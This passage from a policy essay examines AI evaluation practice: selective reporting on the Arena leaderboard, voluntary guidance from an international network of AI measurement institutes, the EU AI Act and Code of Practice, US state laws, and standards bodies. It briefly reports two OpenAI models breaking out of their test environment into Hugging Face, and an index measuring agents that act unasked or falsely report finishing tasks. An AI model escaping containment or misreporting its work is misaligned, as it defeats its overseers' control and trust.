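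The part of the gain due to luck shrinks as people vote on the released model. If the best of ten scores is 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 6 points. By then, the developer may already have received its launch publicity.

Meta's Llama 4 entry involved a different kind of selection. The version near the top of the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters. Arena added the downloadable version and promised to tighten its rules. New votes on the experimental version would not have corrected this problem, because they would have produced an accurate score for a model that people could not download.

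Developers can be selective with fixed tests too. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the setup could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other models meaningless.

### Unequal access to the votes

Arena also gives developers data they can use to improve their models. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it, while others had to rely on public data or ask for 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

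Arena accused Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of its leaderboard statistics. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The researchers give separate figures for models whose weights anyone can download (29.7%) and fully open-source models (8.9%). The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To test how useful the data is, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena.

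| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred a model's answers to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge. Arena objected that a fixed test with an AI judge is not the live leaderboard. ArenaHard does rank models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters, but this doesn't guarantee that training on Arena data would raise a model's live score as much. Some smaller gain on the live leaderboard seems likely, partly because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

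### Arena's rules and standing in late 2026

Singh and colleagues proposed five changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* shows that by October 2026 Arena had clearly adopted only one and partly addressed others.

| Proposal | Arena's rules by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers see private results and may withdraw a variant. Once a public model enters testing, Arena publishes its score. |
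| Limit the number of private variants | No stated limit except the system's capacity |
| Retire the same share of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Choose contests where more votes would most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Since July 2025, Arena has also given more weight to contests between models that appear less often. Since September 2025, it has marked a score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and the mark stays until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score at launch, before the model is public elsewhere, must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. This rule addresses the Llama 4 problem directly, but readers still can't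 see how many variants a developer tried.

Developers kept using Arena despite the criticism. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, eight months after it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. In October it raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists new models added to Arena's leaderboards as late as 3 December.

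This persistence is consistent with a strong network effect, but Arena also kept changing what it offered, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. It added leaderboards for coding, documents, video and AI agents, so users could move to new kinds of test without leaving the site. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which measures whether agents take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. Arena's paying customers may also value its data more than its public ranking.

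Arena has a conflict of interest because some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Arena as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it is taking on this role. The conflict does not show that Arena favours its customers, but it gives Arena a financial reason to avoid strict rules.

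### Disclosure, limits and outside testers

A developer that runs ten private tests and publishes only the best result is still using the common leaderboard, so it keeps the full benefit of a shared method and also gains a few points. This is the same prisoners' dilemma as selective reporting among the ten evaluators, except that Arena's rules permit the practice.

Someone with authority over all the developers could change this. Arena is well placed to require disclosure because it already has the score of every variant tested on its site, whereas a benchmark maker has to detect contamination in a coding test. If Arena published only the number of variants, readers could at least discount the winner's score. Publishing all the scores would also show how much the variants differed. But developers might then enter fewer unreleased models, which help to attract voters. They could also compare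 variants privately with paid raters, outside Arena's rules.

Limiting the number of private variants would reduce the bias but not remove it. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three at a time. In the table of repeated tests, choosing the best of three still adds 9 points on average, compared with 22 for the best of 27. Under a limit on simultaneous tests, a developer could also test three variants, withdraw them and enter three more, so the limit should cover a whole model launch.

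Independent testers could instead choose a released model, test it a set number of times and publish every result. The developer could not then hide low scores or submit a special version. Someone other than the developer should pay for the testing, or at least the payment should not depend on the results.

### Hidden questions and a simulated market

Hiding a test's questions makes it harder for developers to prepare for them. In October 2026, Dave and colleagues published a simulation of what might happen if benchmarks hid their questions. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of consumers over 40 one-month rounds. By the end, 13 benchmarks score the companies' models on different mixtures of six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Language models make the decisions for the companies, their funders and a regulator in one version, while fixed rules determine them in another.

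The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When they replaced public benchmarks with hidden ones in the version with language models, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In the version with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

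The gap can widen because the hidden questions in this simulation test a slightly different mix of abilities. Suppose a public clinical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. A model that scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge would get 60.5. If the hidden questions weight the two equally, its score would rise to 65, although it is no more useful to doctors. A model with the opposite strengths would drop from 69.5 to 65.

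Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which the hidden questions tested the same mixture as the public ones. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. Hiding the questions did not, by itself, have a consistent effect in the simulation. The shift in the mixture represents several things, including memorised answers and questions written to be harder, so the results cannot show how much a real benchmark would gain by preventing memorisation.

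A simulation like this can show that a result follows from a set of assumptions, and which of those assumptions matter. This one produces a coherent example in which hidden questions make some scores more misleading, enough to reject the claim that secrecy must always help. It can't show how often this happens. The count of ten and three depends on choices such as which benchmarks exist at the start. When the researchers included a test of specialist knowledge from the beginning, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the fixed-rule runs. They did not check whether any real benchmark's hidden questions shift credit this way, and they write that the simulation "predicts no real market".

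## The international network of AI safety institutes and its voluntary guidance

Arena can set conditions for developers because it runs the site where they compete. The government institutes that test AI have no similar power over one another or over private evaluators, so ten of them have tried to agree on methods by negotiation. In July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance, which is voluntary.

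### Ten members and a change of name

The network dates from November 2024, when the US government hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the network had refocused on the science behind evaluations. The UK institute coordinates the network for 2026 and took the lead in drafting detailed guidance.

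The US member has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

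### Testing together

Before they wrote guidance, the institutes ran joint tests, including one of whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led that test, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea contributed, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

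The same countries took part in a later exercise on AI agents, again led by the UK, Singapore and Japan. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. An agent can reach an acceptable result through unacceptable steps, so a tester who checks only the final answer may miss the risk.

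A joint test can show whether two institutes that think they are using the same method get the same result, which written guidance cannot do. But these exercises are hard to connect to the network's later guidance, whose bibliography lists neither. The guidance does recommend that evaluators read transcripts of what a model did, which is consistent with the agent exercise, but it refers them to a paper on log analysis by UK and US staff for the details. The United States has had the most influence on the written guidance but is not among the participants listed for either exercise.

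### From February's list to July's guidance

In December 2025 the US centre hosted the other members and people from industry in San Diego, alongside a major AI conference. The network published the results in February 2026 as eight points of agreement and five open questions. The network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, develops five of the eight points in detail and mostly omits the other three.

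| Point of agreement, February 2026 | Treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective | Three steps, from the purpose of the test to whether it measures the intended ability |
| Make methods transparent and repeatable | Instructions on logs, version numbers and records of changes |
| Match the test conditions to the purpose | A long section on getting a model to show what it can do |
| Check quality throughout | Small trial runs, transcript reading and human checks on AI judges |
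| Strengthen validity | Questions to ask about each benchmark, and estimates of uncertainty |
| Report each evaluation separately | No equivalent |
| Make the main findings easy to understand | No equivalent |
| Consider different languages and cultures | Languages mentioned only in the introduction |

The last omission is surprising because the members had run an exercise on languages. The guidance's narrow scope may explain it, since the guidance is mostly about measuring capabilities and the exercise concerned safety rules.

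By July, three institutes had each answered one of the five open questions, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their answers. France's institute recommended that evaluators short of money and time first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold material such as dangerous biological data or techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone.

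These papers contribute to a discussion more than they set out settled positions. The joint guidance still describes how to set priorities on a tight budget as an open question, even though France published its answer at about the same time. The two remaining questions were whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm, and how flexible a template for reports should be. The template's flexibility affects how easily reports from different institutes can be compared, because a fixed template would make every institute report the same details.

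### What the guidance fixes and leaves open

The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers, and assumes the evaluator is using an existing test.

The guidance's firmest instructions concern procedure and record-keeping. Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they begin. They should grade every model's outputs using the same criteria and graders, and if an AI model does the grading, compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Whenever they change a prompt or setting, they should record what they changed, why, and what effect it had. They should also keep full logs and record the model version, the company that served it and the exact version of the test code.

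Evaluators choose the benchmark, the prompts, the number of tries, the model's reasoning effort and how to combine the tries into one score. The network has good reason to leave prompts open, because an evaluator learns little about what a model can do from a prompt that works badly on it. Identical prompts are therefore not always fair. But the choice of metric alone can change a result greatly, as the mug question from *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

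The network also excludes several kinds of test:

- tests of agents
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- assessments of professional skill that need a specialist to judge them
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, for instance, an internet search
- open-world evaluations, a newer type of test.

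The guidance also doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. This is a sensible choice, and the members can presumably agree on automated tests more easily. But the excluded areas include much of what a government wants to know about a dangerous model. The members plan to work on agents next.

### How two careful evaluators can disagree

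The guidance is far from a common test, as one of its most specific recommendations shows. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score on a set of questions stops rising will overstate what the model can do, for much the same reason that the best of many private Arena scores is too high. The network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts that share no questions. The evaluator uses a few questions (two to five, for example) to explore, typically 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score.

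An evaluator with a 200-question benchmark could use four questions to explore, 146 to tune and 50 for the final score. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error of the score is about 3.5 percentage points on all 200 questions and 7 percentage points on 50. The network warns that these proportions are only a rule of thumb and that a very large benchmark would not need such a large tuning set.

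If the benchmark does not come with a split, each evaluator is supposed to make its own. Suppose two institutes follow this guidance when testing the same model, which always solves half of the 200 questions and always fails the rest. If each picks its final 50 at random, on average the two sets will share only 12 or 13 questions and the scores will differ by about 7 points, purely because of the split.

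The instruction to score consistently is similarly limited. An evaluator that follows it treats all the models in its own comparison alike, but two evaluators that follow it may still use different rubrics. If one institute's grader is strict and another's is lenient, their scores will not match even if each grader is consistent.

Records make such differences easier to find and fix. The guidance asks evaluators to document both the split and how they allocated the questions. If the first institute publishes its split and its rubric, the second can reuse them. The common method would then come from the second institute copying the first, and the guidance would only have made the copying easier.

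The guidance does less to address dishonest reporting. It recommends that evaluators keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded. Outsiders who saw this record would be able to tell if a setting had been chosen to flatter the results, but nobody checks it. The glossary describes preregistration (fixing the research plan before collecting data) as best practice for AI evaluations, but the instructions themselves recommend only that evaluators decide in advance what they are testing for.

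### The US draft underneath

The network's main source is a US document, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The US centre released it as a first public draft on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the network's points of agreement, and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and is meant for technical staff at any organisation that tests AI, including developers and companies that deploy AI.

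The US draft has three main sections, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance has two, with almost the same titles as the draft's first two. Two of the February points that have no equivalent in July are about reporting, which the draft's third section covers. The guidance also takes its three design principles (comparability, realistic conditions and cost control) from the draft, and its main text refers to the draft ten times, mostly to direct readers to more detail.

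The network's members were building on NIST's first draft before the public comment period closed. Their July guidance cites that draft, and many entries in their bibliography have an access date of 27 March 2026, four days before the deadline.

By early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's updates showed no final version of AI 800-2. This is weak evidence that none had been published, because the list also omits the January draft. A final version might also appear under another number. In November, NIST issued a new draft of its guide to attacks on AI systems, formerly AI 100-2, as SP 2400-102, according to the catalogue entry for Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. If AI 800-2 is renumbered too, the network will have to update its references, which would be a small switching cost.

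The network followed the UK institute rather than the US one on how to bring out a model's abilities. It calls this work "capability elicitation", the UK institute's term, where the US draft has "performance optimisation". The three-way division of questions also comes from the UK institute, which had published its approach to elicitation in 2025. For testing in businesses, the guidance refers readers three times to a starter kit from Singapore. The bibliography lists one European Union document and nothing from the institutes of the other six members.

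Whoever had already written something detailed on a subject tended to supply the network's text on it. This looks like path dependence, but it is more likely to come from the work saved by reusing a text than from a network effect. A committee with a deadline would reuse a text even if no one else had adopted it. The US draft may also contain ideas from other institutes, since the members met in San Diego the month before it came out.

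The network's next topics may help to settle this. The July guidance does not cover human uplift studies and instead cites the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, for advice on them. On 24 November NIST published a draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. If the network later takes up uplift studies, a US text will already exist. More guidance is available on agents. METR, Singapore's government and several academic groups have already published some, and AI 800-2 covers agents in part.

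### Whose text leads

The American and British accounts of the network differ in emphasis. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US centre with founding the network and says the February agreement "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft of AI 800-2. According to NIST, the US participates to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence", and the centre will continue to advocate for US interests. The UK institute's account of the same agreement describes it as the members' joint work and doesn't mention the US draft. In July, however, the UK institute named AI 800-2 as the most notable of the publications the guidance builds on.

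Neither account mentions a dispute over whose text should lead. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, *D*, the extra benefit of having one's own method chosen, is small here because no member has to give up its own method. The UK keeps its elicitation protocol and Singapore keeps its starter kit. In August 2026, weeks after the joint guidance, NIST (2026) announced a further framework, TEVV-Athlon, which is designed to be customisable and assesses the real-world effects of AI systems. A shared template for reports would raise *D* because members would have to change what they publish. The template is one of the questions on which the February discussions reached no consensus.

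The US centre, which wrote the leading text, is also in some trouble. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and former officials say the government has asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. The story also reports that the centre stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped. However, the centre published the uplift draft two weeks after the story.

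AI 800-2 could keep its place even if the US centre weakens. The draft is public, so the other members can keep citing it or copy what they need into the next edition of their own guidance. This might even be easier if the US is no longer revising the original.

### Cheap to adopt and cheap to leave

In the example of the ten evaluators, each of the nine other users of a method was worth 1 point because their results could be compared. Guidance that leaves the test, the prompts and the settings open makes results only a little more comparable. If each other user is worth 0.1 points instead, an evaluator that stops following the guidance loses 0.9 points of network benefit. If the extra record-keeping is a 2-point burden, the evaluator will stop even if all nine others continue, unless the records are useful enough to it for other reasons.

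The practices in the guidance are often useful to an evaluator even if no one else adopts them. Small trial runs catch bugs before an expensive test, and full logs let an evaluator answer a developer who disputes a score. These benefits could keep the guidance in use for years with very little contribution from network effects.

The guidance may have a stronger effect through the tools it recommends. It advises evaluators to use a shared framework, such as the UK's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. A new evaluator who follows this advice will write code for one of them, and that code is harder to abandon than a set of principles. The guidance also advises evaluators to consider whether others have reported results on a benchmark before choosing it. This favours tests with an installed base, although the guidance also recommends checking for saturation.

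Another recommendation is that evaluators check that a model is running properly by comparing early results with the scores that its developer or others have published, and investigate large differences. This helps catch faulty software, but it also makes the developer's own score a reference point. An evaluator who gets a lower result may look harder for mistakes than one who gets a higher result.

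### Evidence of use

Institutes helped write the guidance, and people from industry and civil society groups joined the members' discussions in Seoul in July. This participation doesn't show that anyone uses the guidance, and neither the guidance nor the UK institute's announcement of it names a developer, an outside evaluator or a non-member government that follows it.

In any case, it would be hard to tell whether evaluators were using the guidance. NIST drew on its work with leading US AI companies to write the draft of AI 800-2, so parts of it probably describe what some testers were already doing. An evaluator who keeps logs and reports margins of error may never have read either document. A test report would be better evidence if it cited the guidance and followed one of its more unusual instructions, such as the three-way split, especially if the same evaluator's earlier reports did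 not.

Government purchasing is one way the practices could spread without a legal duty on developers. The US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, and NIST presents AI 800-2 as useful for procurement. If agencies began to ask for results in the AI 800-2 format, sellers would have a reason to use it regardless of what other sellers do.

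China is the most important country outside the network. The US centre, a member, has evaluated several models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese companies. But Chinese institutes have no vote on the guidance, and the US government describes its role in the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. That gives them a political reason to avoid a text built on a US draft, even if they agree with every practice in it. They would lose almost nothing by adopting the practices under another name. If a Chinese laboratory keeps good logs and publishes its prompts, another institute can check its results without knowing the rulebook it follows.

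## Evaluation requirements in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test the most advanced models but lets them choose the test, although the Act would be a likely place for governments to impose a common one. US state laws on advanced AI also leave the choice to developers. Under the Act, a developer that sells one of the most advanced models in the EU without testing it properly risks a fine or an order to withdraw it, whereas ignoring the institutes' July 2026 guidance carries no penalty.

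### The EU's duty to test

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice those at or near the frontier. By default, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, its provider must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

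The article names no protocol or tool. Its requirements that protocols be standardised and reflect the state of the art are in tension, because agreeing on a standard takes time and the state of the art may have changed by then.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own evaluations and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), adds that the office can have a model taken off the market. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that in July the Commission adopted procedural rules for its evaluations, which cover access through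 APIs (interfaces that let outside software use a model).

The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August by sending formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

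### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories to the Code get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the Act. But according to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Act, the formal presumption comes with European harmonised standards. Developers can rely on a code only until such a standard is published, so a future standard could displace the Code.

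Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers full evaluations, which developers must complete before putting a model on the market. Developers must ensure that these evaluations have three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | Ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are accurate for the conditions of the test | Large enough samples, repeated runs, keeping test data out of training |
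| External validity | The results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | Recording how the test differs from real use, testing in varied environments |
| Reproducibility | Other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Outside replication, giving code and data to the AI Office, using public tools |

These rules can disqualify a test without naming it. For example, a developer could hardly claim that a score on SWE-bench Verified had internal validity if its model had memorised the fixes.

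The Code lists many evaluation methods, including benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and human uplift studies, but does not require a particular test or piece of software. It does require developers to try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Evaluators also need enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than a model already judged safe or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Lighter routine tests during development do not have to meet the requirements in Appendix 3.

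The Code's glossary defines a method as "best practice" if providers of systemic-risk models accept it as the best available. This definition creates a network effect, because a method gains some legal value from being popular. But the Code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A developer therefore cannot defend an outdated test merely by showing that all its rivals use it.

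Other clauses still slightly favour shared methods. Using public tools is one way to show reproducibility, which helps frameworks such as Inspect. An evaluator can qualify by having designed a widely used evaluation method, though a PhD or three years of relevant experience also counts.

The Code does more than the voluntary guidance to discourage selective reporting. Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outside readers therefore usually could not compare a published score with the tests behind it, although an official could.

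### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws regulate mainly through developers' own safety frameworks, in which each company publishes how it will identify, test for and manage serious risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it incorporates national and international standards. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework. SB 53 does not specify which test a developer should use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

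New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

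An audit will not necessarily make tests more alike, because if the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, two companies can pass with different benchmarks, prompts and thresholds. Auditors may still make methods more similar over time, because a firm that audits several developers will probably reuse its checklist and ask why one of them does something unusual.

For now, the laws seem more likely to standardise the paperwork than the tests. A company covered by all four laws has good reason to write one framework that satisfies them all. METR (2025) has published a free template with clauses matched to the EU Code, which anyone can copy. The template saves a developer work whether or not others use it, but regulators and auditors who read many similar documents may come to expect the format.

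### How a legal reference could strengthen lock-in

The ten hypothetical evaluators each got 13 points by staying with an old method, 6 by leaving alone and 15 by leaving together. Suppose a law names the old method, and anyone who uses another must give up 3 points to prove that it is equivalent. Leaving alone then brings 3 points and leaving together brings 12, while staying still brings 13. All ten therefore prefer to stay, and meeting to coordinate a switch no longer helps unless the law changes.

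The law can also have the opposite effect. If it deducts 8 points for using the old method, an evaluator gets 5 points for staying with it and 6 for switching alone. Each evaluator therefore switches without waiting for the others, and once all have switched, they get 15 points each and incur no penalty.

A test named in law would also acquire an installed base of people and records. Compliance staff would learn its rules, auditors would train on it, and lawyers would know which results the regulator had accepted before. Past filings would make any change harder to explain. For example, a company that had defined its danger threshold as a score of 60% on one test would need to work out the equivalent score on the new one and defend that choice. Most of these are switching costs, but the shared pool of auditors and accepted results would add a network effect.

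The EU Code creates a mild version of this problem through its exemption for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Suppose both models score 97% on a saturated test, but on a harder test the reference model would score 20% and the new one 45%. The new model would look eligible for the exemption on the saturated test, even though it is much more capable.

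The Code limits this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and by withholding the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds for concern. But the developer then has to pay to run the reference model on each new benchmark, which gives it a reason to keep the old one. However, the Code requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, which gives staff a regular occasion to replace tests that are no longer useful. Developers must also explain each update in a numbered list of changes.

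### When passing the check replaces reducing the harm

A law that requires evidence of testing may produce the evidence without improving safety much. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this with two players, an AI vendor and a "deployer", such as a hospital that builds the vendor's model into its work. In their model, lock-in means the deployer's dependence on its vendor, not dependence on a test.

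The vendor chooses how much to let others inspect its product, *t*, and how much to spend on reducing harm, *e*. The deployer buys only if *t* reaches a required minimum, which could be a set of documents and standard test results. The deployer then chooses how closely to monitor the product, *m*. More inspection and monitoring make evidence of harm more likely to emerge, and the vendor pays penalties only if it does.

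Monitoring is worthwhile to the deployer only if the deployer can act on what it finds, such as by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. A high switching cost *s* weakens that threat. In the model, the deployer's ability to recover its losses is divided by 1 + *s*.

Burnat and Davidson's worked example starts with a 60% chance of harm, which the vendor's effort reduces to 0.6 − *e*. The required minimum for *t* is 0.2, and most other quantities are 1. The two players' best choices then satisfy

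*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + Δ

Here Δ is the extra pressure from independent audits, and *e* cannot exceed 0.6. The vendor never raises *t* above 0.2, because more openness would cost money and expose it to more penalties.

| Setting | *s* | Δ | Monitoring | Vendor's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
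| Lower lock-in, no audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Lower lock-in and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

In the first two rows, the vendor fully meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance. Switching costs make it worse because a deployer that cannot easily leave monitors less. Less evidence then emerges, so the vendor has less to fear from penalties and spends less on safety.

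Lock-in is only part of the problem. With no switching cost, the same equations still give a 21% chance of harm, while independent audits eliminate the harm at any level of lock-in once Δ reaches about 0.42. These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, and the model has one vendor and one period, so it leaves out competition and reputation. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become a ceremony that contributes little to Δ.

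The AI Office could use its power to test models to apply that independent pressure, but 36 people can run only a limited number of evaluations. An incident in July 2026 showed how much regulators depend on developers for evidence. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

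If every buyer accepts a shared evaluation standard as the minimum, vendors could have little reason to reveal more than it requires. But common tests could also help a dissatisfied buyer judge whether a rival's model would do the same job, which would make switching easier and monitoring more worthwhile.

### Formal standards and the frontier

Some regulators already leave technical detail to formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the EU, companies that build AI systems to harmonised European standards will be legally presumed to comply, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Legislators avoid writing technical rules themselves, and companies know in advance what regulators will accept.

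Formal standards could also reduce duplication. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would lower the cost of operating across borders, even between countries that regulate differently. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, points out that several companies often share responsibility for one AI product, with one supplying data, another training the model, and others adapting and deploying it. A standard can specify which company checks what. Yoo expects such standards to differ between industries, so a hospital and a bank might need different tests of the same model.

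For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about how much standards bodies can do for advanced AI, using bias in language models as their case. They found that these bodies have strong reputations and careful procedures, but that few companies adopt their AI standards. Large technology firms can pay people to work on standards full-time, while one interviewee said that civil society experts struggle to find five hours a week. Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from this work.

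Roberts and Ziosi explain the low adoption using Abbott and Snidal's distinction between standards meant to make products work together and standards meant to prevent harm to other people. Companies readily adopt the first kind, but they usually need a push from regulators, customers or concern for their reputation to adopt the second, which includes most AI standards. This suggests that network effects will do less to spread a safety standard than they did to spread railway gauges, though software that lets evaluators exchange tests is more like a railway gauge.

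The slow pace of standard-setting is another obstacle. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If a committee had started work on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI released it in August 2024, an 18-month process would have ended in February 2026, the month OpenAI told developers to stop using it. A 36-month process would still be running. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems now start to apply in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Commission proposed the postponement partly because harmonised standards were not ready.

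Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" questions, on which experts largely agree, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Faster groups, including AI safety institutes and industry consortia, would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications for testing new models. For instance, a formal standard could describe the evaluation process, while a consortium such as MLCommons supplied the benchmarks.

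Benchmarks go out of date quickly, which supports this division. Committees could standardise sample sizes, margins of error and record-keeping with little risk that the rules would be obsolete when published. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) drew such practices from statistics, psychology, biology and other established fields. Many of these practices long predate language models.

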